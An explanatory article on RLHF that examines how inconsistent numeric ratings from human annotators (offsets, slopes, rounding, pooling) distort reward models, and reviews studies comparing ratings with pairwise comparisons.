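# Inconsistent numeric ratings as a limitation of reinforcement learning from human feedback

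## What is wrong with numeric ratings, and how do they distort a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it where people can recognize good behavior more easily than they can write a rule for it, such as in a chatbot's answers to open-ended questions. First, people judge some of the system's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good people would find an output, including outputs nobody has judged. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original system so that its outputs score higher on the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this approach up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated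 robots and Atari-playing systems using people's choices between video clips a second or two long. Developers of large language models later made RLHF a standard stage of training. Between rounds of data collection, the algorithm uses only the reward model's scores, so a systematic error in those scores becomes part of the training goal.

The human judgments come in two main forms. A rating is a number that a person gives to one output, on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. A comparison is a person's judgment of which of two outputs is better. Each form has its own way of fitting a reward model, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the two as the popular choices for language models. With ratings, developers minimize the squared error between the reward model's score $r(x_i)$ for output $x_i$ and the rating $s_i$ that a person gave it:

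$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(s_i - r(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

With comparisons, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that makes the probability of preferring one output depend on the difference between two hidden scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

People choose $a$ 50% of the time when the gap is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, over all the comparisons, which pushes the chosen output's score above the rejected one's. This loss constrains only the gap between two scores, whereas squared error trains the reward model to match the number a rater wrote down.

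### The complaint against ratings

The best-known statement of the problem is in a survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). It lists the tradeoff between the richness and efficiency of feedback types as a "fundamental" limitation, meaning one that nobody could fully overcome without leaving RLHF behind. According to the survey, scalar feedback, another name for ratings, is significantly more expressive than comparisons but can be poorly calibrated. People often cannot tell how to put a number on an example's success, and trying to do so takes more mental effort than comparing two examples. Ratings are also more susceptible to inconsistency between annotators, and the order in which people see the examples biases them. A slider that records how strongly a person prefers one output to another combines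 ratings and comparisons, but it requires more sophisticated models of how each annotator responds. A Likert scale, which has a handful of fixed grades from very bad to very good, makes collection simpler, but a model can learn the opposite of the true ranking from it when common assumptions fail.

Casper and colleagues rely on other studies for these claims rather than measuring the effects themselves. For inconsistency and order effects, they cite Yannakakis and Hallam's *Rating vs. Preference*, which asked 76 children and 36 adults how they felt after playing games and found significant order effects in the ratings but not in the pairwise preferences. Nobody in that study rated the output of an AI system. The slider comes from *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), in which people judged the paths of robots. The claim about reversed rankings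 rests on a proof in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), which is about ranking text generators rather than training them. The passage is a reasonable list of possible problems, but most of its evidence comes from neighboring fields. It also doesn't explain what poor calibration would do to a reward model, which would require a model of the rater.

### Offsets and slopes

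The simplest useful model gives each rater $j$ two personal constants:

$$s_{jx} = \alpha_j\, q_x + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{jx}$$

Here $s_{jx}$ is the rating that rater $j$ gives to output $x$, and $q_x$ is the output's quality. The offset $\beta_j$ is the rater's general leniency or strictness, the slope $\alpha_j$ is how much the rater's score changes per unit of quality, and $\varepsilon_{jx}$ is noise. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits this equation to ratings on a 0–100 scale, using a reward model's score in place of quality. In this equation, miscalibration is variation in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ across raters, which means that raters systematically differ in how they turn the same perceived quality into a number.

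Treating a rater's scores as a linear function of true value is a simplification. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, let each reviewer's scores be any increasing function of true value, and they warn that real miscalibration is often complex enough to violate linear models badly. The linear model is still enough to show how miscalibrated ratings distort a reward model, and raters with more complicated curves will distort it at least as much.

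Suppose two people rate the same answer 4 and 8. The gap could come from miscalibration, where both think equally well of the answer but use the scale differently. It could also be random error, the $\varepsilon$ term, if one of them was careless and would have written 6 on another try. Another possibility is drift over time, where a rater's offset changes between Monday and Friday because of fatigue or because a run of excellent answers raised the rater's standards. Finally, the two may disagree about what is good, one wanting brevity and the other wanting detail. In that case there is no single $q_x$, and the model requires a separate $q_{jx}$ for each person.

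Two numbers alone are not enough to tell these causes apart, but a better-designed dataset can help. If the same person rates the same answer twice in one session, the difference between the scores is mostly random error. A steady shift in a person's scores between sessions suggests drift. If two people rate the same fifty answers and rank them the same way but give different scores, the cause is probably miscalibration. If their rankings differ by more than noise can explain, no increasing function will convert one person's scores into the other's, and they are judging by different standards.

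Annotators who apply different standards may still share the same values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can be perfectly consistent on repeated items, so consistency checks alone will not reveal the problem. Clearer instructions would fix it, whereas a real conflict of values requires a decision about whose values count. The paper also describes people who hold no view and supply a number because the task requires one.

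Telling the causes apart matters because a remedy for one can distort the ratings when the cause is another. Averaging over many raters is the right response to random error, but when raters really disagree, the average may be a position that nobody holds. Subtracting a strict rater's offset corrects miscalibration, but if that rater scored low because the answers were worse, the subtraction removes real information about their quality.

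### A worked example

Suppose output P has quality 5 and output Q has quality 6. A lenient rater adds 2 points to every score, and a strict rater subtracts 2. Both raters have a slope of 1, and there is no noise.

| Output | Quality | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

If the lenient rater scores only P and the strict rater scores only Q, the data contain a 7 for P and a 4 for Q. Q, the better output, looks three points worse because the raters' offsets differ by four points and the outputs' quality differs by only one. If both raters score both outputs, P averages 5 and Q averages 6, which is the right order. Each rater's offset affects both averages equally, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. This works for any offsets as long as the same people rate everything, which almost never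 happens at the scale of RLHF.

Slopes are harder to remove. If one rater thinks Q is better than P by 1 unit of quality and a second thinks P is better than Q by 2 units, on average they favor P by half a unit. But if the first rater has a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 0.5, the first scores Q 2 points higher, the second scores P 1 point higher, and the average puts Q ahead by half a point. The winner changes even though both people rated both outputs and neither made a mistake, because the first rater, who spreads scores more widely, gets four times the weight per unit of quality.

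That example assumes that one person's unit of quality equals another's, which a skeptic could reasonably reject. Without that assumption, "on average they favor P" has no meaning, and no set of slopes is correct. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that giving everyone the same 0–100 scale does not give them the same units, since one person may score between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Building on a 2003 result by Boutilier, they show that averages across people are sound if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the number given to each. A translation task might come close to meeting this condition if raters see a correct and an incorrect reference. Open-ended conversation, which is most of what chatbots do, has no agreed best answer to set the top of the scale.

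A common response is to standardize each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, did this to 5-point ratings of translations before fitting a reward model by squared error. In the example of the two slopes, standardization produces a tie. Each rater has scored only two outputs, so each ends up with one score of +1 and one of −1. This removes the slopes, but it also removes the information that the second rater cared twice as much.

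### When pooling does harm

Developers usually pool everyone's ratings and discard the information about who gave which. A reward model that minimizes squared error on pooled data converges on the average rating for each output. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version: least-squares regression converges on the expected value over whatever "hidden context" affects the judgments but is missing from the model's input, and the rater's identity is one such context. For raters who agree about quality, the average is

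$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[\alpha_j \mid x]\; q_x + \mathbb{E}[\beta_j \mid x]$$

Everything depends on whether the two expectations on the right vary with $x$. If developers assign raters at random, they do not. Both are constants, the average rating is a stretched and shifted copy of quality, and with enough data the reward model ranks outputs correctly. The offsets then act as extra noise, which costs money but introduces no bias. With offsets of +2 and −2 equally common and no other noise, each output would need about 32 ratings, each from an independently drawn rater, before a one-point difference between two outputs reached twice its standard error. (A reward model can share information between similar outputs, so the real bill is smaller.)

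Now suppose that the strict raters get the medical questions and the lenient ones get the recipes. The term $\mathbb{E}[\beta_j \mid x]$ equals −2 for medicine and +2 for cooking, so the best possible fit to the data penalizes medical content by four points relative to cooking. More data will not remove this penalty, because the error is in the average itself. Raj describes pooling as confounding differences in calibration with the reward signal, which is what happens here.

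Some of that error is harmless in the reinforcement learning step. The algorithm chooses among answers to a given prompt, so a penalty that falls equally on every possible answer does not change their ranking. The error does harm when answers to the same prompt differ in the penalized feature. For example, a chatbot asked about a diet could mention a drug interaction or leave it out. If the reward model has learned the strict raters' offset as a penalty on medical vocabulary, the answer that mentions the interaction loses points for its subject matter, and training makes the chatbot less likely to give it. The same thing can happen if a newly hired, stricter team rates only the newest model's outputs, or only the long answers.

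When people also disagree about quality, differences in their slopes distort the reward model even with random assignment. The model converges on an average of their opinions weighted by each person's slope, as in the example where the opinion of the person who spread their ratings widely won.

### Rounding can reverse a preference too

Offsets and slopes need at least two raters to cause trouble. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that a Likert scale can go wrong with one, even if that rater is perfectly consistent and regards the grades as evenly spaced. They suppose that the rater feels a utility $u$ between 0 and 5 for each text and rounds it up to the next whole number. The amount added by rounding is $r = \lceil u \rceil - u$. Let system X be truly better than system Y, so that its texts have the higher average utility. Averaging the Likert ratings reverses that preference when

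$$\mathbb{E}[u_X] - \mathbb{E}[u_Y] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[r_Y] - \mathbb{E}[r_X]$$

For the ratings to reverse the true order, the gap between X and Y must be smaller than the extra amount that rounding adds to Y's average. Suppose every text from X has a utility of exactly 3.0 and gets a 3. Half of Y's texts have a utility of 2.1 and get a 3, and half have 3.1 and get a 4. X is better by 0.4 on average, but Y's mean rating is 3.5 against X's 3. Since rounding up adds at most one point, the order can reverse only if the systems' true averages are less than a point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that such small gaps are common, because new systems tend to be small improvements on old ones.

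Rounding can make two texts tie, but it can reverse their order only in averages over many texts. RLHF is still vulnerable because reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so a system that produces Y's mixture of texts would earn more expected reward than one that produces X's. When Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had people rate stories on a 5-point scale, the ratings recovered only two of five expected preferences and put human-written stories significantly below those of the largest GPT-3 model of the time, a result they call likely incorrect. This fits their argument, but the experiment does not separate rounding from the scale's other faults, so it does not show how often rounding causes reversals in practice.

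### What a comparison removes

Suppose that one person compares P with Q by choosing whichever they would have scored higher. The difference between the two scores is

$$s_{jQ} - s_{jP} = \alpha_j\,(q_Q - q_P) + (\varepsilon_{jQ} - \varepsilon_{jP})$$

The offset $\beta_j$ cancels, so, noise aside, the lenient and the strict rater from the table both choose Q. Slow drift cancels too if the rater's standard does not move between the two readings. The sign of the quality difference remains, provided the slope is positive. The fitting step does not bring an offset back in, because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. All this requires the same person to have judged both outputs. A developer who constructs a "comparison"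 from the lenient rater's 7 for P and the strict rater's 4 for Q will wrongly conclude that P is better.

The slope does not cancel. If the noise has the shape that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, rater $j$ prefers Q with probability $\sigma(\alpha_j(q_Q - q_P))$, so a rater with a high slope picks the better output almost every time, while one with a slope near zero chooses almost at random. Researchers who model annotators individually use this form. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) multiplies the difference between two scores by a coefficient for each annotator, which can be negative for someone who reliably reports the reverse. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar coefficient that runs from 0, for random labels, to 1, for a fully committed annotator. An annotator's coefficient need not match the slope of their ratings, because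 comparisons reveal the ratio of slope to noise, and someone with sharp judgment who uses only the middle of a 100-point scale has a small slope but little noise.

Pooling comparisons can therefore cause the same error as pooling ratings. Of the two raters who disagreed earlier, one favors Q by 1 unit with a slope of 2, and the other favors P by 2 units with a slope of 0.5. Over many repeated comparisons, the first chooses Q 88% of the time and the second chooses it 27% of the time. The pooled share for Q is 57%, so a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks Q first. If both slopes had been 1, the share would have been 43% and the model would have ranked P first. Standard training does not account for differences in slope because it uses the same slope for every rater.

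## How inconsistent are people's ratings, and are comparisons better?

The most basic test of a rater's consistency is to have them rate the same output twice. Preference datasets seldom allow this because annotators rarely see an item again, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that come close.

In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models together, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, with an example to mark each end of the scale.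 The prompts were requests to a chatbot rather than its answers, and most were deliberately borderline.

### One person, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

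Neither percentage reliably measures how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and a different answer may deserve a different score. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold on a pool of 43,933 pairs, gives 54.9%. PRISM's average gap of 23.7 points is also hard to reconcile with the lower figure. If four pairs in five were less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to differ by about 60 points on average. But the larger pool probably includes many different answers to the same prompt, so 54.9% is no better as an estimate of error.

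In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt is worse than the other. For example, people rated a request for pupils' personal details an average of 23 points higher than a question about how a school records grades, which seems sensible. The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a better test of consistency. In those pairs, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, 12% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for a way around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version.

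Ordinary imprecision could explain some of this inconsistency. If every rating had normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 29% of repeated ratings would differ by more than 15 points, which matches the data. But only 3% would differ by more than 30 points, far fewer than the 17% observed. So most people give roughly the same rating twice, while a minority of scores are very far off. The differences aren't all random either, since phrasing affected the ratings. One wording of the reactor request scored 15 points higher on average than the other.

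In PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. This is one of 44 cases Ghafouri and colleagues selected because a person's scores for an identical answer from the same model were at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of the 44 the annotator had no real preference to report. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, we cannot tell from these cases how often people rate an identical answer consistently.

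PRISM's interface suggests a more mundane explanation for some of the 44 cases. After the opening turn, it showed two replies from the same model to the same message, and short replies can be identical. In one case, a participant scored the same reply 100 and 50. The reply answered a thank-you and mentioned the user's investments, so the model is unlikely to have written it in two separate conversations. The two copies probably appeared side by side, and the participant moved one slider to pick a winner.

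Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They simulated panels of five annotators, using a score of 50 to separate harmless from harmful. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11, or 7.3%. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages, although a developer would apply only one of the filters.

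In that analysis, "inconsistent" also refers to how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to that person's scores in general. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones can therefore look inconsistent. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering makes the data stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found no demographic or psychological trait that would let a developer screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. Repeating items is a cheap alternative, since they estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation job.

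These analyses measure the gap between two ratings but ignore which came first, so they can't separate drift and order effects from random error. Detecting drift would require checking whether people's repeated scores move in one direction during a session. The relevant evidence on order effects is still Yannakakis and Hallam's study of game players, who showed these effects only when rating.

### The same experts using both formats

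Repeated ratings show how noisy ratings are, but not whether comparisons are less noisy. Testing that calls for the same people to judge the same items both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Five experts per category first rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

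The ratings varied in both ways that the offset-and-slope model describes. Experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1s and 5s) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may come from differences between the paintings, since each category had its own panel. But the ratings varied this much even though the experts had calibrated by studying reference paintings for every level of the scale, which they could look back at any time.

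Zhao and colleagues then turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Offsets between experts can't explain the gap, because ranking each expert's scores already removes them. A strict expert and a lenient one who order the paintings identically have a W of 1. The gap must come from something else, such as noise or the coarseness of a five-point scale, which leaves many of the 50 paintings in a category tied.

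Effort may also explain the difference. The experts spent about 108 hours making 45,900 comparisons, but only about 7 hours making 3,750 ratings. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs, so the comparison rankings average many judgments of it, while each rating is a single judgment. The experts also made the comparisons after the ratings, when they already knew the paintings.

Zhao and colleagues tried to control for the number of judgments. They converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs that the experts had compared, then measured agreement pair by pair. Agreement was still higher for comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 against 0.309, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This control removes the benefit of averaging 24 comparisons into one ranking. It does not equalize the work, because each expert made 612 comparisons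 and only 50 ratings for each quality.

Ratings may even have been the more efficient use of expert time. A ranking from one expert's comparisons took about seven hours and correlated 0.86 with the whole panel's comparison ranking. A ranking from three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half and correlated 0.91 with the whole panel's rating ranking. This is only suggestive, because the two correlations are measured against different rankings and each panel includes the experts being tested.

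Comparisons left a different problem. They put the paintings in order without showing whether the best one was excellent or merely the best of a poor set, and since experts compared only within categories, nothing linked a landscape to a figure painting. Zhao and colleagues took the missing scale from the ratings. For each category and quality they picked up to six anchor paintings, ones that the experts had rated 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement. They then estimated hidden scores $q_i$ from the comparisons using Elo, the chess rating system, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each match. After every pass through the data they pulled the anchors back toward their rated levels. Finally they converted the hidden scores to the 1–5 scale:

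$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a q_i + b)$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the anchors from all the groups together, which put the categories on a common scale. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties gave almost the same scores. Without the anchors, the average gap between the two methods' scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points. Because both methods used the same anchors and conversion, their agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right. It does show that a few ratings on which people agree can put the results of thousands of comparisons on a common scale.

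An expert can take in two paintings at a glance, but comparing two long chatbot answers means reading both and perhaps checking their facts.

### An older result in favor of ratings

In 2018, before RLHF was common for language models, Kreutzer and colleagues ran a machine translation study that favored ratings over comparisons. An earlier attempt to improve translation using 148,000 ratings by e-commerce users on a five-star scale had failed, apparently because the ratings were unreliable, so they collected new judgments under controlled conditions. Sixteen students rated 800 English translations of German sentences from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. A quarter of the items appeared twice.

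Agreement between students was poor in both formats, with an alpha of 0.231 for ratings and 0.239 for comparisons. Standardizing each student's ratings raised the alpha for ratings to 0.282, so the students used the scale differently, but most of their disagreement had other causes. Students agreed with their own earlier judgments somewhat more often when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant with so few people. They also found comparing slightly easier.

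People often cite this study for a much larger advantage for ratings, an alpha of 0.51 against 0.39 for comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues got those figures after dropping the students who were least consistent with themselves, using a different cutoff for each group. That left 8 of the 16 students who gave ratings and 5 of the 14 who made comparisons. When they dropped contested items instead of people, comparisons had a slightly higher alpha, 0.35 against 0.32.

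The training results are stronger evidence for ratings because they directly test what RLHF needs from human judgments. A reward model fitted to the ratings predicted translation quality better than one fitted to the comparisons, with rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.13 against a standard measure of translation error. Kreutzer and colleagues then used each reward model to train a translation system. BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

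Greater rater reliability probably doesn't explain this result, because ratings also won, 28.2 to 27.8, when a formula supplied the judgments instead of people. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect, however, that their simulated comparisons were a weak signal, which would have favored ratings in that test. With only 800 translations, the reward model may have learned more from a number for each one than from a choice between two. It also learned from standardized scores averaged over several raters per item, which RLHF projects seldom pay for.

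The experiment used small recurrent networks, which modern language models have replaced, so its BLEU scores are weak evidence about training a chatbot today. Even within translation, Zhao and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which side-by-side judging produced better agreement than marking errors in one translation at a time. Still, Kreutzer and colleagues showed that ratings can beat comparisons when several people rate each item and the scores are standardized.

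### When the two formats disagree

Kirk and colleagues chose ratings for PRISM partly because ratings can be converted into comparisons but not the other way round. The conversion assumes that someone who rates one answer 5 and another 4 would also choose the first in a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on a chatbot's answers to 500 instructions. Crowdworkers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 or chose between two of them, and either format could produce a tie. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of the pairs.

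That figure counts a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement. Most of the mismatches are of this kind:

| Result for a pair of answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats gave opposite winners for only one pair in seven, but their agreement was still not good. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Counting ties, the formats matched on 41% of pairs, compared with 33% by chance.

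Not all of this disagreement can be attributed to the format. Different workers did the rating and the comparing, 13 in each group, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as the same annotators. People also disagree when they use the same format. When a fourth worker made the same comparisons as three others, they matched the majority of the three only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings by showing workers both answers together and asking them to score each from 1 to 7. These scores conflicted with the original ratings on 58% of pairs, so the two ways of collecting ratings disagreed about as often as ratings and comparisons did.

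People may look for different things in an answer when they can compare it with another. Workers' explanations suggest that they weighed density and accuracy differently when rating one answer than when comparing two. If so, part of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons comes from a change in standards, and correcting for leniency would not remove that part.

### Why the studies reach different answers

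The three studies that collected both formats differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | Translations | Chatbot answers | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Separate groups of students | Separate groups of crowdworkers | The same experts |
| Rating scale | 1–5 | 1–7 | 1–5 |
| Pairs each item appeared in | 1 | 1 | About 24 |
| Main measure | Alpha on scores and choices | Match between formats | Agreement between rankings |

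How well comparisons work probably depends most on the number of pairs per item. Comparisons did best in the study that collected the most of them. A single comparison shows which of two translations is better but gives no information about the other 798, while 24 comparisons show quite precisely where a painting ranks.

Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. Alpha on raw ratings treats a strict rater and a lenient one as disagreeing even when they rank everything identically, while Kendall's W ignores that difference. The translation study used alpha, so it penalized ratings for differences in strictness until the scores were standardized. The painting study used Kendall's W, so it never penalized them. Bansal and colleagues' 59% comes from comparing two formats, which could each be perfectly reliable and still disagree because people judge by different standards in each.

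Developers want a better model, and agreement is only a proxy for that. Bansal and colleagues found that whether ratings or comparisons produced the better model depended on how people judged its answers. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot, and people judged the picks against an older OpenAI model's answers. When people judged by comparing, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.0 with the rating-trained one.

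## Why did comparisons become standard, and what did they give up?

The switch to comparisons came before most of this evidence. Christiano and colleagues explained in 2017 that they collected comparisons mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots. They report no measurement of this, so the claim rests on their experience of trying both.

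"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested how the feedback format affects training. In the standard setup, a program took the rater's place and reported only which of two video clips had the higher total reward. In one experiment, the program instead reported each clip's exact total, and the reward model was trained to predict those totals with a squared-error loss. On the robot tasks, with 700 judgments, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information than a choice. On Atari games, with 5,500 judgments, the two formats often gave different results, but neither was consistently better.

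Human miscalibration can't explain the robot result, because a program reported the exact totals. Christiano and colleagues think the rewards probably varied so much in size that the regression became difficult. The largest numbers dominate squared error, so missing a total of 1,000 by 10% adds a hundred times as much to the loss as predicting 0 for a total of 10. In the Atari games, they had removed this difficulty by clipping the rewards, so the reward model predicted little more than whether a reward was positive or negative. A 1-to-5 rating scale is also narrow, so the robot result is weak evidence that comparisons would train a better chatbot.

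Human comparisons were somewhat noisy too. On most of the Atari games, people's choices worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason for the shortfall.

### How language models inherited the format

OpenAI researchers applied the method to text two years later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of four continuations or summaries, so that one reading of the prompt covered more options. They explain in a footnote that they avoided scores because people in early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number. Again, they give no data. They add that comparisons were "almost as useful" as scores on synthetic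 tasks, a weaker claim than the robot result.

Developers dropped ratings gradually, as Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) describe in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, labelers ranked several answers to each prompt and also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. OpenAI split the rankings into pairs and trained the reward model on them. Starting with work at Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023, most developers trained their reward models on comparisons alone.

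Agreement on these comparisons was only moderate. Casper and colleagues collect figures from three early language-model projects, in which annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If one answer in every pair were better, and each person independently had the same chance of picking it, those rates would mean that each person was right about 75% to 87% of the time. The figures cover only comparisons, so we can't tell from them whether ratings would have been worse.

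Dsouza and Kovatchev tested that directly. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers in both formats, with two students per pair. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (which, like alpha, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.48 for the 1-to-5 ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that included the strength of the preference. When they reduced both formats to a winner or a tie, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons, at 0.40 versus 0.38 for ratings. They report no evidence for the usual assumption that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous to make. With two students per item and deliberately vague instructions, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it provides more evidence than the founding papers did.

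### A test with matched data

Most studies of ratings and comparisons measure the judgments themselves. Wang and colleagues, in a paper at ICLR 2025, compared the reward models trained on each format, in what they describe as the first head-to-head test on properly matched data. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Both kinds of reward model started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers then used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, to measure how often each reward model scored the better of two answers higher.

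| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, using only the winner | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points. Multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, nearly closes the gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded.

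Using both formats helped more than using either one alone. The 93.7 score comes from training a model on ratings and then continuing on comparisons, and extrapolation pushes the model's weights further in the direction the second stage moved them. The two kinds of judgment probably contain different information, since annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

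The conditions favored ratings, though. Annotators saw both answers while rating them, so each person applied one standard to the pair. Several people judged every pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences. They also dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and the 22% with no clear winner, which raised the weighted kappa for agreement on the comparisons from 0.49 to 0.88. The experiment shows that regression is a good way to train a reward model on data this clean, but not how well it would work with one rating per answer from a large pool of strangers.

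### What a choice leaves out

A score learned from comparisons has no fixed meaning. The best model in the table scored RewardBench answers between −33.5 and 2.7, while the regression model's scores stayed close to the 0-to-4 range of its training data, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can use the regression model to discard every answer that scores below 2. The other model's scores are useful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. The painting study in the previous section had the same problem.

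Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is, and this can change which behavior training favors. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values one type of action, A, at 1. The evaluator values another type, B, at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its merits. B's average is 4, so a reward model trained on ratings by squared error would score B higher. But A wins 60% of direct comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores A higher by about 0.4, and would do so even if the evaluator valued B at 10,000 instead of 10.

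The example works only if the reward model can't distinguish B's good cases from its bad ones. If something in the text separates them, the model can learn from comparisons to rank the good cases above A and the bad ones below it. The loss occurs when the difference has a hidden cause, such as how carefully the evaluator was reading that day.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a more general result that doesn't depend on hidden causes. They show that no algorithm that learns only from judgments of which of two answers is better can pick the most preferred language model for every possible set of preferences and every set of models a developer could build.

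The proof needs only two prompts, a medical question and a request for a birthday poem. One language model gives a better medical answer, a second writes a better poem, and they are otherwise identical. Ann thinks the medical improvement is worth 10 and the better poem is worth 1, so she prefers the first model. Bob's values are reversed, so he prefers the second. But both of them choose the better medical answer and the better poem, so their comparisons are identical. An algorithm given only the comparisons must return the same model for both people, and it will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because Ann and Bob would agree on those too.

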